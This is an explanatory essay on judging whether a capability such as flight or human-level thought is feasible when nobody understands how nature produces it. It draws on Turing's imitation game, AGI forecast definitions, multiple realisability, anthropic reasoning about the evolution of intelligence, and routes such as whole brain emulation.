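# Judging whether a capability is feasible when nobody understands how nature produces it

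## The question, and how to state the capability being judged

Judging feasibility from nature means deciding whether people could build a system that does what some living thing does, when nobody can fully explain how the living thing does it. Flight was such a case for most of the nineteenth century, when nobody could say how a soaring bird gained height without flapping. Thought is the case that gets the most attention now, and neuroscience has no complete account of how brains produce it. Investors and governments often have to make the judgement before the science is finished.

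A flying bird shows that something heavier than air can fly, but it is much less clear that it shows a person can build a flying machine. A bird grows from an egg and mends its own feathers, and no workshop can build something that does either. Two people can agree on every fact about the bird and still disagree about the machine, often because they are asking different questions.

A *capability* is something a system can do, described by its performance rather than its method. For example, staying in the air for an hour is a capability, and flapping is one way to achieve it. A *natural example* is a living system that has the capability, and the *natural mechanism* is the process that gives it that capability. A *route* is a way of building a system with the capability, whether or not it resembles the natural mechanism. A fixed wing with a propeller and a flapping wing modelled on a crow's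 are both routes to flight.

"Unknown mechanism" can refer to different kinds of ignorance. Sometimes people know the parts but not the principle. Biologists can name a chain of signalling molecules that helps turn short-term memories into long-term ones in fruit flies, sea slugs and mice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes experiments in which altering one protein in the chain left an animal's short-term memory intact but stopped long-term memory from forming. Knowing these parts in detail still doesn't explain how a brain finds the one memory it needs. In other cases the principle came first. Opticians understood in the seventeenth century that the eye's lens projects an image onto the retina, long before chemists knew anything about the pigments that absorb the light. A camera maker can use the principle without knowing about the pigments, so ignorance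 of the details matters much less to a builder in that case.

### Three questions in one word

Calling a capability feasible may mean only that physical law permits it, which one natural example is enough to establish. A stronger claim is that the capability is *feasible in principle*, meaning that physical law permits it in some system that people could build, with no claim about cost or date. The strongest claim is that it is *feasible in practice*, meaning that people can achieve it with stated resources by a stated date. A failed project is therefore evidence against feasibility in practice at that time and on that budget, but it may not be evidence against feasibility in principle.

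The answers differed for about a century in the case of the general-purpose calculating machine. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes the natural example, a clerk or "human computer" who follows fixed rules from a book and works on paper. Nobody knew how the clerk's brain did the calculations. Charles Babbage, a professor of mathematics at Cambridge from 1828 to 1839, planned the Analytical Engine, a machine of wheels and cards, to do any calculation that such a clerk could do. He never completed it, but Turing credits him with all the essential ideas, and by 1950 electronic machines built on the same ideas were working in Manchester and elsewhere.

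The capability was feasible in principle, but Babbage did not achieve it with the means he had. Even a finished engine would have been a modest success by later standards. Turing puts its speed above a human computer's but about 100 times below that of the Manchester machine, itself one of the slower ones of its day. Someone in 1840 would have been wrong to conclude from the unfinished engine that general mechanical calculation was impossible, or from the soundness of the design that the machine was coming soon, since it was still about a hundred years away.

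### Task, level, conditions, cost

An assessment starts with a written target that describes the required performance, before anyone argues about how to achieve it. The *task* is what the system has to do. The *level* is how well it has to do it, measured against a named standard such as an error rate or the median adult. The *conditions* are how long the trial lasts, what help the system gets and who judges. The *resources* are the money, energy or hardware the system may use. If the question is about practical feasibility, the target also needs a date.

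In the classic example, Turing wanted to discuss whether machines can think, but found the words too vague and replaced the question with a game. In its original form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as with the man and woman.

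Turing's forecast fills in nearly every entry, though it leaves out money. He believed that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The storage figure is his estimate of the resources needed, and is about six thousand times the 165,000 digits of the Manchester machine. He treated separately the more basic question of whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well in the game, which is a question of feasibility in principle.

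Turing stipulated very little about the machine's inner workings. He wanted to allow even a machine that its builders could not explain because they had developed it largely by experiment. He did restrict the game to digital computers, partly to exclude a human being grown from a single skin cell, which he thought would be a great feat of biology but not the construction of a thinking machine. He argued that this restriction is milder than it looks because a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that jumps between a finite number of definite states. That argument does not by itself show that a digital computer can mimic the brain, since Turing concedes that, strictly speaking, everything moves continuously and no machine jumps between states.

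A target like this can be too hard in ways that are irrelevant to the capability. A machine might do something that counts as thinking, but do it so differently from a man that it loses the game. Turing called this objection a very strong one, and his only answer was that it would not matter if some machine did play well. A pass is therefore good evidence of the capability, but a failure is only weak evidence against it. For example, a machine has to hide its skill at arithmetic to pass for a man. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for about thirty seconds before answering 105621, which is a hundred too low.

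Including the natural mechanism in the definition of a capability does more damage than including a quirk of the natural example. Defining flight as what an animal does by flapping, for instance, excludes aeroplanes. Turing discussed a similar mistake about electricity, to which people attached importance because nervous systems and modern computers are both electrical. Babbage's engine was to be wholly mechanical, and since all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, Turing concluded that electricity could have no theoretical importance. He advised looking for similarities of function instead. If the definition includes the mechanism, an assessor ends up judging whether people can copy an organ, and a well-founded "no" to that question may have no bearing on whether they can achieve the result.

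The opposite mistake is to leave the level so loose that any outcome counts. The term "human-level" often has this problem. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI with the breadth of a human mind. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that even under a definition such as "AI that can match humans at most tasks", people can argue about which tasks count and which humans set the standard. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), the consultancy Forrester declared that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra met the definition of AGI that Forrester had published thirteen months before. Forrester deserves some credit for not changing its definition in the meantime. But a reader told only that AGI has arrived and is barely competent learns almost nothing about which jobs the system can do.

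A vague aim can be made precise quickly, but the target needs a level that somebody can check. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* discusses a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. Forecasts need precise questions, so the blog's author asked an AI forecasting system how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7 per cent for the United States. A cut of a quarter would be a different target with its own probability. The forecast included the caveat that the United States does not routinely count colds across its population, so the rate could halve without anyone being able to show it.

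Conditions and cost matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can cope with unfamiliar environments and work out how they behave. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model on this test. With the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, Astra could carry forward notes that it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7 per cent for $26,000. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations, it scored 99.9 per cent for $19,000. If someone had predicted a score of 90 per cent by the end of 2026 without naming a harness, people could disagree about whether the prediction was correct.

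### The same function in different materials

Stating a target by performance makes sense only if more than one kind of thing could meet it. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, which *Multiple Realizability* (Endicott, 2005) explains as variability in the mechanism and materials from which a type of thing can be made. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hilary Putnam brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1967 to argue against theorists who identified every kind of mental state with some kind of brain state. His example was pain, which mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel despite having very different nervous systems. An identity theorist has to find one physical-chemical state that all these animals share and that occurs exactly when pain does. Putnam thought it almost certain that no such state exists.

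In its simplest form, the argument has two premises. The first is that some mental kinds can occur in several distinct physical kinds. The second is that a mental kind that can do so is not identical with any one of them. It follows that some mental kinds are not identical with any one physical kind. In 1972, Ned Block and Jerry Fodor added everyday examples, including the mousetrap, which people make in many ways and recognise by what it does.

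The minds in Putnam's evidence all belong to animals. The argument also includes silicon androids and Martians full of green slime, but only as beings that seem possible, since nobody had one to examine. Multiple realisability also fails for some things. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts memory as a probable case but rules out water, presumably because a clear liquid with a different chemistry would not be water even if it quenched thirst.

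The main objection, which Lawrence Shapiro published in 2000, is to the first premise. He counts a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one as the same realisation, because the metal makes no difference to pulling corks. Devices that do a job in relevantly different ways, he argues, share few of the properties that matter, and hardly any laws hold of both except "numbingly dull" ones, such as that all mousetraps can catch mice. That leaves little reason to call them one kind. He concludes that either there is only one realisation or there is no single function for the two to realise. Polger and Shapiro (2016) extended the objection in a book, casting doubt on how general multiple realisation is in the cognitive sciences. Carl Gillett replied that Shapiro takes a function and its realiser to be properties of the same thing, while defenders of multiple realisation allow a whole to have the function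 and its parts to realise it.

The objection matters less for feasibility judgements than for the philosophy. Shapiro's dilemma concerns whether mousetraps form a kind that a science could study, but a householder with mice needs only the dull generalisation that mousetraps catch mice. Likewise, an assessor needs only some buildable system that reaches the stated performance, whether or not it shares any interesting laws with the animal.

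The debate also carries a warning that the level of detail in a target partly determines how many ways there are to meet it. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale observed in 1999 that believers in multiple realisation tend to describe mental functions coarsely and brains finely, which makes different brains appear to perform the same function. Mark Couch made a related point about eyes. Octopuses and primates both see, but their eyes have different pigments, retinas and ways of focusing, so they respond to different stimuli and with different reaction times. If the target is to form an image and act on it, there are at least two natural ways to meet it. If the target is to match a primate's response to every stimulus, the octopus doesn't meet it. As the target becomes more detailed, fewer mechanisms can meet it, until perhaps only a copy of the natural one can.

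### How the definition moves a forecast

Forecasts of AGI show how much the answer can depend on how the capability is stated. In October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general AI system" and 8 November 2030 for the "first general AI system".

An early version of the weaker question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, spells out what a single unified system would have to do:

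- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for conversational programs;
- score 90 per cent or more on Winograd schemas, short sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
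- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

As the title shows, Metaculus once called this target plain AGI, and only later did it become "weakly general".

The criteria for the "first general AI system" are harder to meet. The copy of the question on the forecasting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes assembling a model car and a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition as potentially too demanding in one way and too lenient in another. Because robotics lags behind other work in AI, the criteria could be harder to meet than building a system that does remote office jobs. They also don't cover long independent projects or new scientific insight, so a system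 could meet them and still be unable to do most of those jobs.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more demanding definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must be able to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the institute's panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with strong records on earlier questions, is 2047. However, a footnote sets a different standard, which is to beat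 *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

Wording does not explain the whole gap between 2030 and 2050. The institute's panel answered in April and May 2026, and in June the Metaculus median for the stronger question was still February 2033. The forecasters also differ. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI, and reports that 33 superforecasters in 2022, using the same definition as Metaculus, gave only a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2048. The 2050 date also assumes that such agreement comes this century. The experts give a one-in-five chance that it will not, so the year by which they think it as likely as not must be later than 2050. A rough interpolation from their quartiles puts that year in the late 2050s.

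The two Metaculus questions give a cleaner comparison because they are on the same site and probably share many forecasters. Forecasts have fluctuated over the past year for both the weaker question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), and the stronger one.

| Reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | about 5 years 8 months |
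| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 | about 4 years 8 months |
| October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | about 3 years 2 months |

Comparisons over time also need a fixed definition. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, could chart how individual researchers had changed their minds about AGI because those researchers had kept to similar definitions. Otherwise, even the direction of change can depend on which definition is used. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved eight months later, while the forecast date for the first general AI system moved about four months earlier.

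## What a natural example shows and does not show

Once the target is written down, an assessor can ask how much of it the natural example proves feasible. The basic argument is an *existence proof*, in which an actual instance of a thing shows that the thing is possible. A bird is a physical object that is heavier than air and stays up, so physical law permits heavier-than-air flight, and at least one arrangement of matter can achieve it. The argument doesn't depend on knowing how the bird stays up, so it holds equally well when nobody understands the natural mechanism.

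When the capability is thought, some philosophers dispute that the natural example, the brain, is purely physical. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats the brain as a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, and reviews several philosophers who disagree. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. But Penrose allows that the brain is a mechanical system that relies on certain quantum processes, and people might build something that uses the same processes, so his objection applies only to ordinary computers. The brain's value as an existence proof is in doubt only if something nonphysical helps to drive it. Chalmers sees little evidence for that, though he does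 not think the matter is entirely settled.

### Where the existence proof stops

An existence proof covers the natural example as it is, including its size, materials, living conditions and the time it took to develop. A crow proves that a crow-sized body of muscle, bone and feathers can fly through air. A wood-and-wire machine carrying a passenger may well be able to fly too, but proving that requires other evidence.

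As an example, the brain has the same limits. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) says the brain makes up 2 per cent of the human body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy. So living tissue can produce human-level thought inside a skull, on a fraction of a person's food, but the first machine to match it might still fill a building. A brain also needs a blood supply, a steady temperature and years of upbringing before it can do most of what people want from a thinking machine.

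A chick grows up quickly, so it is easy to overlook how long its design took to develop. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* imagines a sceptic about flying machines who objects that evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds. The sceptic is right that a bird doesn't show that anyone can develop flight quickly, but it doesn't show that development has to take that long either.

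The existence of birds does not quite prove that artificial flight is feasible in principle, because the only known way to make a bird starts with other birds. An assessor also needs some reason to think that people can make something with the same capability. Birds are still a counterexample to any argument that would also rule out bird flight, such as the claim that nothing heavier than air can stay up.

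### What nature lacks

A natural example proves that something is possible, but it is usually a mistake to treat the lack of one as a sign that it is impossible. People can communicate by radio and fly into orbit, although no animal has evolved either ability. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution and relatively easy for a modern civilisation.

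Mutation produces variants that differ slightly from existing organisms, and natural selection favours those that leave more offspring. Evolution is therefore likely to reach a capability only if a chain of small changes leads to it and most of those changes are useful when they occur. A poor wing may still help an animal glide, but a partly built orbital rocket is useless. People can design the whole rocket and make all its parts before any of them does anything useful. Even a freely rotating wheel seems hard to reach by small steps. According to *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, biologists know of only three occasions on which one evolved.

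Bostrom and Sandberg have a useful test for such cases. For any proposed human enhancement, they ask why people haven't already evolved it. One possible answer is that evolution lacked the tools or materials. Another is that conditions have changed. For example, a brain that uses a lot of energy was a greater burden when food was scarce. A trait may also be valuable to people without helping them have more descendants. If one of these answers fits, the lack of a natural example is very little evidence against the capability. If none fits, and the capability would have been useful and reachable by small steps without using many resources, its absence is some evidence that it is difficult. Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution about assuming that evolution lacked the tools, since it has often achieved with primitive means what people still cannot do with the best technology.

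### From a blind process to engineers

Many writers have tried to infer more from natural examples than that a capability is possible. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, argued that if evolution has produced something, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. He concluded that people could match evolved intelligence in about the time other technological achievements had taken.

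Moravec's support for this is weaker than it looks. He writes that if a device is too difficult for our technology to build, we shouldn't expect to find it in the biological world. He then presents it as the converse that anything we do find there is not impossibly difficult to design. But each claim is roughly the contrapositive of the other, so the first can't support the second. If he meant the technology of 1978, the claim was false, because nobody could build a seed. If he meant the technology that people will eventually have, he assumed what he needed to show.

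Chalmers sets the argument out more carefully:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means artificial intelligence of at least human level, "before long" means within centuries, and defeaters are things such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build AI. Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that evolution works without foresight, so people, who have some, ought to be able to produce such intelligence much faster. He notes that a critic could say evolution needed a history too complex to reproduce, or an enormous amount of luck. He responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise easier to accept, but a critic who suspects extraordinary luck can now reject the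 first instead. Chalmers still finds the first premise plausible and claims only a prima facie case for the conclusion.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break the second premise into smaller steps. The first is that evolution's success shows that intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution. The next is that if so, it is not extremely difficult for engineers, who will probably manage it before too long. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this second step depends on optimism about engineers, which needs its own evidence. With enough optimism, the evolutionary argument becomes redundant, because engineers could be expected to solve even the problems that evolution cannot.

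*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) objects that the ideas then current in AI might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. If what is missing is an idea, evolution's success doesn't show when somebody will have it. Shulman and Bostrom also consider rerunning evolution on fast computers, which needs fewer ideas, but they judge that a straightforward simulation would be out of reach even after another century of hardware progress.

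### Why observers always find intelligence at home

Shulman treats evolution as an upper bound on difficulty. If blind search could produce a feature, intelligent search should need less effort, and perhaps far less. But this argument works only if Earth was a fairly typical attempt. If evolution fails to produce intelligence on nearly every planet, Earth's history greatly understates the effort required. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* raises the same problem for estimates of AI's computing needs that are based on the computation done by evolution.

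The worry is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because only some outcomes could have been observed. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* gives an example. Each of us has an unbroken line of ancestors going back to the earliest microbes, although 99.9 per cent of all species have gone extinct. Our unbroken ancestry does not show that lineages usually survive, because those that died out left no descendants to trace their ancestry. Carter (1983), a physicist who wrote about the origin of intelligent life, drew the general lesson that our observations are biased by the special conditions our existence requires.

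Shulman and Bostrom apply this to intelligence by comparing two scenarios. In one, human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. In the other, it requires so much luck that it develops on only one such planet in 10^1000. In either case, every civilisation that investigates its own past will find that evolution produced intelligent beings on its planet.

Suppose that intelligence evolves on one in ten planets with life if it is "easy" and on one in a million if it is "hard", and that we start out thinking the two equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the starting odds by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under the two hypotheses. If somebody had picked a planet with life at random and found intelligence there, those probabilities would be 1/10 and 1/1,000,000. Their ratio is 100,000, so the odds would become 100,000 to 1 in favour of "easy".

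But nobody picked Earth at random. The people doing the calculation live here, and they couldn't be doing it on a planet where intelligence never evolved. Given that they evolved on their own planet, the probability that they find intelligence there is 1, whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay even.

This assumes that there are enough planets for somebody to evolve somewhere under both hypotheses. With ten billion planets that have life, "easy" gives about a billion civilisations and "hard" about ten thousand. With only a thousand such planets, "hard" would give a 99.9 per cent chance that nobody evolved, so the existence of any civilisation would be strong evidence against it. The one-in-10^1000 scenario avoids this objection only if the universe is vastly larger than the part astronomers can see.

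The selection effect applies to intelligence, which observers need, but not to the echolocation of bats and dolphins, because people could have evolved on a planet without it. Shulman and Bostrom imagine two theories that start out equally likely. Under the first, 1 per cent of planets with observers like us have echolocation, and under the second, all of them do. Finding echolocation on Earth makes the second theory 100 times as likely as the first.

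Flight is a similar case. Nautilus' *You Don't Need a Big Brain to Fly* (2025) reports that flight evolved three times among vertebrates, in bats, birds and pterosaurs. Somebody in 1850 assessing whether flying machines were feasible could therefore have ignored the selection effect almost completely. The exception is that flying animals and human observers depend on some of the same earlier developments, such as complex cells, which could have been extremely lucky. The evidence therefore shows only that flight is not very hard to evolve once there are animals with muscles and nerves.

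### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether the even odds for intelligence are correct. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1000. Suppose you are one of these people, you know the rules, and you learn that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

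Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, a group such as "humans" or "intelligent beings". Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. A low number is certain after heads but has only a 1 in 100 chance after tails, so learning that yours is low raises the probability of heads to 100/101.

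Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning that the number is low cancels this out, leaving even odds.

If the reference class is "evolved intelligent beings", SSA gives the earlier result that our having evolved does not favour either "easy" or "hard". SIA weights each hypothesis by the number of observers like us that it predicts. In the example with ten billion planets, that means a billion civilisations against ten thousand, or 100,000 to 1 for "easy". A planet picked at random gives the same answer, so accepting SIA restores the simple evolutionary argument.

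Both rules have awkward consequences. With Shulman and Bostrom's original figures, SIA favours easy intelligence by about 10^1000 to 1. Even if all the other evidence, including the biology, made hard intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard-intelligence hypothesis is false. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. SSA avoids these results, but its answers can depend on the reference class. In the coin story, if the class includes only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, the discovery no longer favours heads.

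SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence, either. People appeared late in Earth's history and see no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose quickly wherever there was life, fewer observers would appear so late and see no aliens. Taken alone, this suggests that intelligence is moderately hard to evolve, typically taking several billion years but arising fairly reliably.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

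Anyone who doesn't rely on SIA needs evidence that the selection effect can't explain. The effect guarantees that every development necessary for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of them happened again in a different branch of life. Biologists call such repeats *convergent evolution*, and Shulman and Bostrom use them to test how lucky our ancestors had to be.

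The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from our line about 100 million years ago, also use tools and seem to have a sense of number. Moravec had emphasized the same animals in the 1970s, with stories of an octopus that uncorked a fishbowl to get at a lobster and of elephants that silenced their bells with mud before raiding banana plantations.

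More recent work on brains makes birds a stronger example. In a 2025 Quanta article quoted by the economist Brad DeLong, Yasemin Saplakoglu reported that complex neural circuits probably arose independently in birds and mammals. Mind Matters (2025) attributes the evidence to a series of studies in *Science*. This evidence makes it harder to argue that crows and people inherited the relevant circuits from a common ancestor.

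Together these animals are strong evidence that evolution did not need extraordinary luck to get from the first simple nervous systems to learning, memory and tool use. That removes one way intelligence could have been hard to evolve, so it should lower the total probability that it was hard. The animals are weaker evidence about the last stretch, from a crow to a person. A chess program beats people at chess, but nobody can easily extend its methods to other kinds of thinking, and an octopus's brain might be a similar dead end.

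The lineages also share a starting point, and comparing them can't show whether that starting point was lucky. For example, Shulman and Bostrom point out that all eyes use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that image-forming eyes evolved about 40 times, which makes them look easy to evolve, but those cases may all owe something to that single early success. Similarly, the ancestor we share with octopuses already had neurons, and perhaps some unnoticed feature that made its nervous system unusually easy to build on.

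No other living species has human-level intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom think this is weaker evidence than it seems that the final stage of evolving it is hard. Humans have driven many species extinct, including, they say, all the other hominids, and now occupy the niche of the dominant tool-user. If the first technological species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will be alone on their planet even where intelligence evolves easily.

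### What the timing of evolution adds

The other source of evidence is when intelligence appeared. Carter noticed that it took about as long to evolve as Earth's whole habitable period, to within a factor of two on the figures he used. If intelligence normally took much less time than that, he argued, we should have appeared much earlier. If it normally took about as long, that would be an odd coincidence, because the pace of evolution has no obvious connection with the lifetime of the Sun. He therefore favoured the remaining possibility, that intelligence normally takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. This counts against the evolutionary argument, because it implies that intelligence never evolves on most planets and, on the few where it does, must appear before the habitable period ends.

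Carter supposed that our ancestors had to pass one or more *hard steps*, which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as essential steps that are unlikely to happen in the time available. In the simplest model, the steps happen in order and the chance of completing *n* of them by time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*. So among planets that are habitable for a total time *T* and complete all *n* steps in that time, the fraction that have done so by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)^*n*.

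Earth is estimated to have about a billion habitable years left, which means intelligence appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through its habitable period. If intelligence required one hard step, 80 per cent of the planets where it evolved would get there at least as early as Earth did. With seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21 per cent, would. With twenty it is about 1 per cent, and with hundreds it is practically zero. The timing therefore makes a long series of hard steps very unlikely. Watson (2008), in *Implications of an Anthropic Model of Evolution for Emergence of Complex Life*, estimates that there were fewer than ten hard steps, with a best guess of four.

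Under the same model, we can infer almost nothing about how hard each step was. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an illustration from Hanson (1998), in which someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error and we hear only about successes. The expected times for the locks range from a hundredth of an hour to 100 hours. In successful attempts, the three hardest locks all take about the same time, because anyone who spent 100 hours on a lock isn't in the sample. Even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take an average of 0.2 or 0.3 hours in those attempts. A single step with odds of one in 10^1000 would therefore leave the same trace in Earth's history as a moderately hard one.

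Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The shortness of that period does not show that there were none. Observers appear only after the last step they need, so if that step produced human intelligence, it would look recent however hard it was.

Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They propose that some of the necessary developments, such as complex cells and animals, could not occur until Earth's surface became suitable for them. Intelligence could then be fairly probable and still appear late, a possibility Carter had dismissed because he saw no reason for a long delay. They present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model and do not claim to have refuted it.

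For an engineer, where the hard steps came matters more than how many there were. Mills and colleagues examine five candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals with many cells, and *Homo sapiens*. Someone building a thinking machine out of computers can skip the first four. If evolution needed luck only for those, intelligence could be extremely rare in the universe without being especially hard to build. More troublingly, evolution may have needed luck to produce some early feature of the nervous system that allowed brains to grow into ours. Other intelligent animals can't rule this out, because octopuses, crows and elephants all inherited that nervous system, and neither can the timing, which is compatible with a single early step.

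## Four kinds of route, three of which need no understanding of the natural process

A natural example shows that a result is possible, but not how to engineer it. The assessor's next job is to list the possible routes, most of which are of four kinds. People can work out the natural mechanism and rebuild it. They can copy the natural system in enough detail that the copy works even if nobody understands it. They can search for a working system by trial, selection or learning. Or they can get the same result from a different physical principle. Only the first route requires understanding the natural process.

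To draw up the list, an assessor looks for at least one concrete proposal of each kind and records what it requires, what is likely to block it and what early result would show it is working. This is worth doing even for a route nobody is funding, since the route may still be feasible in principle.

| Route | What it requires | What typically blocks it | Early sign that it is working |
|---|---|---|---|
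| Understand and rebuild | An explanation detailed enough to build from, and parts that can play the same roles | The explanation doesn't arrive | A crude device works, and changing it has the effect that the theory predicts |
| Copy in detail | Measurements of the natural system and a medium that can reproduce it | Nobody knows which details matter | A copy of a small system behaves like the original in tests that its makers did not fit it to |
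| Search | A cheap test that separates better attempts from worse ones, and a great many attempts or examples | There is no good test, or the search would take too long | Scores on unseen cases keep rising as the search gets more examples or computing power |
| Use a different principle | A known physical effect that gives the result | Materials, energy or cost at a useful scale | Bench apparatus gives a small but measurable yield |

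Many projects combine these kinds of route. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular angles. Designers of image-recognition software later borrowed the cortex's layered arrangement and had the software learn the details. Such a project is best listed under whatever it still lacks. Two routes that lack the same thing share an obstacle, so they shouldn't be counted as two independent chances of success.

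### Waiting for an explanation

People who understand the mechanism they are rebuilding know why their device works and can usually predict how changes will affect it. But nobody can plan when an explanation of the mechanism will be found.

The lobster's stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about thirty neurons that produces rhythms for the stomach muscles. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, discusses it in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), quoting Matthew Cobb's book *The Idea of the Brain*. According to Cobb, biologists have a clear map of the connections and have studied the ganglion for decades, but still cannot fully explain how it works, partly because the same neuron can behave very differently in different animals. Byrnes says he did not check Cobb's references. But if explaining thirty neurons is even roughly that hard, a project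 that needs a full explanation of the human brain could take centuries.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation is the best-developed proposal for copying something that nobody understands. The basic idea, as Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe it in *Whole Brain Emulation*, is to scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

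They distinguish an emulation from a simulation. Suppose a system takes an input *I*, has a state *x*(*t*) that changes according to *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and outputs *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system, with its own rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation if it also produces them in the same way, meaning that *F* is the same rule as *f* apart from a relabelling of the states.

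Even the looser standard, taken strictly, is probably too high for a copy of a brain to meet. As few as three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the copy and the original grow until the two diverge. But brains work despite their own noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest accepting a model whose errors are smaller than that noise.

People copying a brain need a database of low-level facts about it and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people could have all of this without understanding how the parts produce intelligence. But they do have to know which properties are relevant. Someone emulating an old computer reproduces the bits in its memory and the operations on them, and can usually ignore the voltages in its circuits. Nobody knows what the corresponding level is in a brain. Copying at a finer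 level is safer but takes far more data and computing power, while copying at a coarser level requires a better understanding of what the omitted details do.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews the seventeen years after the roadmap. Mapping has improved most. In 1986, researchers published the first *connectome*, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. It covered the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, against roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Researchers have also completed several connectomes of adult fruit flies, which have about 140,000 neurons. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes one of a male fly and reports that a fully proofread map of a zebrafish brain is on the way.

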